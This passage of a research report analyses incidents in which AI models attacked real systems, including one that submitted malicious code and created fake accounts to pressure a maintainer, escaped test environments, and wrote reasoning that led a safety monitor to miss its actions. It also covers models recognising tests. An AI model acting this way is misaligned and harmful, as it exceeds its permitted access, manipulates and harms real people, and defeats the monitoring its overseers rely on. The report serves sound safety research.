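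Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity made it more likely to keep going, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

The research model's decision to stop was weaker evidence of good behaviour than it first seemed. When Anthropic replayed up to ten steps from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten steps gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 steps. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

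Whether the target was real still affected the research model's behaviour. The model never stopped when a fictitious company name replaced the real one, and it always stopped when researchers added a statement to its reasoning saying that the target was real. After Anthropic added an instruction that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, the model ended the exercise every time within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its exercise eight times, but the command didn't work.

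Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether access was permitted than on evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of continuations, and in 67% after researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A direct prohibition reduced it to zero. This suggests that clearer instructions could have prevented the harm. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state what is off limits and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may be false. It also asks them to check that the exercise can be solved.

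The evidence favours a mixture of the two explanations. The false information gave the models a genuine reason to misread their situation, and at least two of them then interpreted new evidence in a way that let them continue. There is no sign that they were pursuing a goal of their own. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

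In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

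AISI then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so a sincere belief that nobody could get hurt doesn't explain those attacks. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree.

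### Looking for the cause in training

Language models practise acting as agents mostly in simulated environments, so they may have learned to assume that an environment is simulated whenever they are unsure. Anthropic raises this possibility and found some episodes that fit it. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's RL episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. For example, it guessed passwords or paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which could not be solved as intended because of a fault. The websites in these tasks were simulated, so the model's assumption was correct in training and became false only during the incident.

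In the tasks concerned, the share of episodes with this justification fell from about 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it, whereas it should have risen if RL had rewarded such reasoning. Milder forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut technically obeys the rules, fell from 3.4% of all episodes to 2.0%. In Anthropic's two newest models, these milder forms stayed level at around 2.5%. Anthropic found no single root cause.

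A training origin is therefore unproven, but these figures don't rule it out. The habit could have come from an earlier stage of training, or it could be a more general tendency to persist until a task is finished, which would look like good work in most training tasks. In CoinRun, the policy that had learned the wrong rule played correctly in every training level, which shows how a check of this kind can miss a fault.

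Two experiments show that training can produce or reduce behaviour like this. In the first, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real RL environments in which models could earn reward by cheating. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, the resulting model broke out of a simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models ever did. So flawed environments can be enough to cause such behaviour, at least in simulation. The experiment doesn't establish that they caused the real incidents, though Anthropic suspects they contributed. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults.

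In the second, Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with more tasks that teach a model to respect limits. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the average score was 5.2 at the starting point, 2.8 after the extra tasks and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this type, but chose the version without them, partly because its employees found it more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

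The second experiment identifies a treatment but not a cause, because extra practice at stopping could reduce biased reasoning regardless of where the habit came from.

### How often it happens

One well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs in all, but seven in 481 million is not the probability that a model will attack a real system, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and many of those would not have involved an instruction to attack anything. AISI's 9 runs out of 43 are closer to a rate, but only for one model in one kind of test.

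The count also depends on how well the search works. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. One of the company's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed. Biased reasoning can therefore make an incident both more likely and harder to find.

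Milder cases may be more common. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four further types of case, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to access data. The company judged that the cases found so far had minimal impact.

### Replaying the incidents in simulation

To study more than a handful of transcripts, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents in which another language model plays the internet and the people on it. One set is a capture-the-flag exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Another consists of ordinary programming tasks that a model can't finish without testing or breaking the boundary around its environment. The table shows the results for five of the models, along with their average scores for biased reasoning:

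| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Tried to cross the boundary | Biased reasoning (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | about 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | about 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | about 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | about 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | about 1.6 |

The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. In the capture-the-flag exercise, however, they did no better than Opus 4.7, so part of the improvement is a recovery from Mythos 5's unusually bad result. Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5 on biased reasoning but took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often, so biased reasoning, at least as this test measures it, can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did.

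None of these percentages estimates how often a model would cause harm in real use. The language model running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an impossible task with unclear limits comes up in practice. More basically, a model that concludes it is in a simulation is right. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. The newer models also did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. If they would have stopped in a real environment, the rate measured in simulation is too high.

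If a robot simulator models friction incorrectly, the error is there whichever policy runs in it. With language models, the gap between simulation and reality depends partly on whether the model can tell them apart, so the same test could become less informative as models become more capable.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that has learned which behaviour testers want may also show it only when it recognises a test, so the simulated rate of harm is lower than the rate in use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 in their studies of the AISI incident because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The newer models' lower rates of harm are consistent with both explanations.

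*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models mention that they might be in a test. The models acted as research assistants at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found no clear case of sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but acknowledge that recognition of the test complicates this result. The figures could also understate recognition, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

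They also tried to make the tests more realistic. They started with Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's commands. Those results can look obviously fake, so the researchers copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. To check the realism, they took logs of their colleagues' real work with Claude Code, summarised each task, and had models do the same tasks in the simulated version. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test.

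Most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. So for everyday programming, the simulated environment was almost indistinguishable from real use. In a separate comparison on the sabotage tasks, Sonnet 4.5 rated the original Petri transcript as more test-like 74% of the time, so the changes had helped there too. But all the models still rated the sabotage tests as more test-like than real work.

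Souly and colleagues distinguish two things that can make a model suspect it is being tested. One is the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, and realistic copies of real environments can largely remove this problem. The other is the task itself. Developers can draw everyday tasks from usage logs, but the logs contain few high-stakes situations because few people yet give models that kind of work. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test whenever such a situation comes up.

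That suspicion doesn't necessarily invalidate a test, because the model may behave the same way in real use if the task looks just as suspicious there. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. The real incidents support this advice, because Mythos 5 justified its attacks on real systems in the same way.
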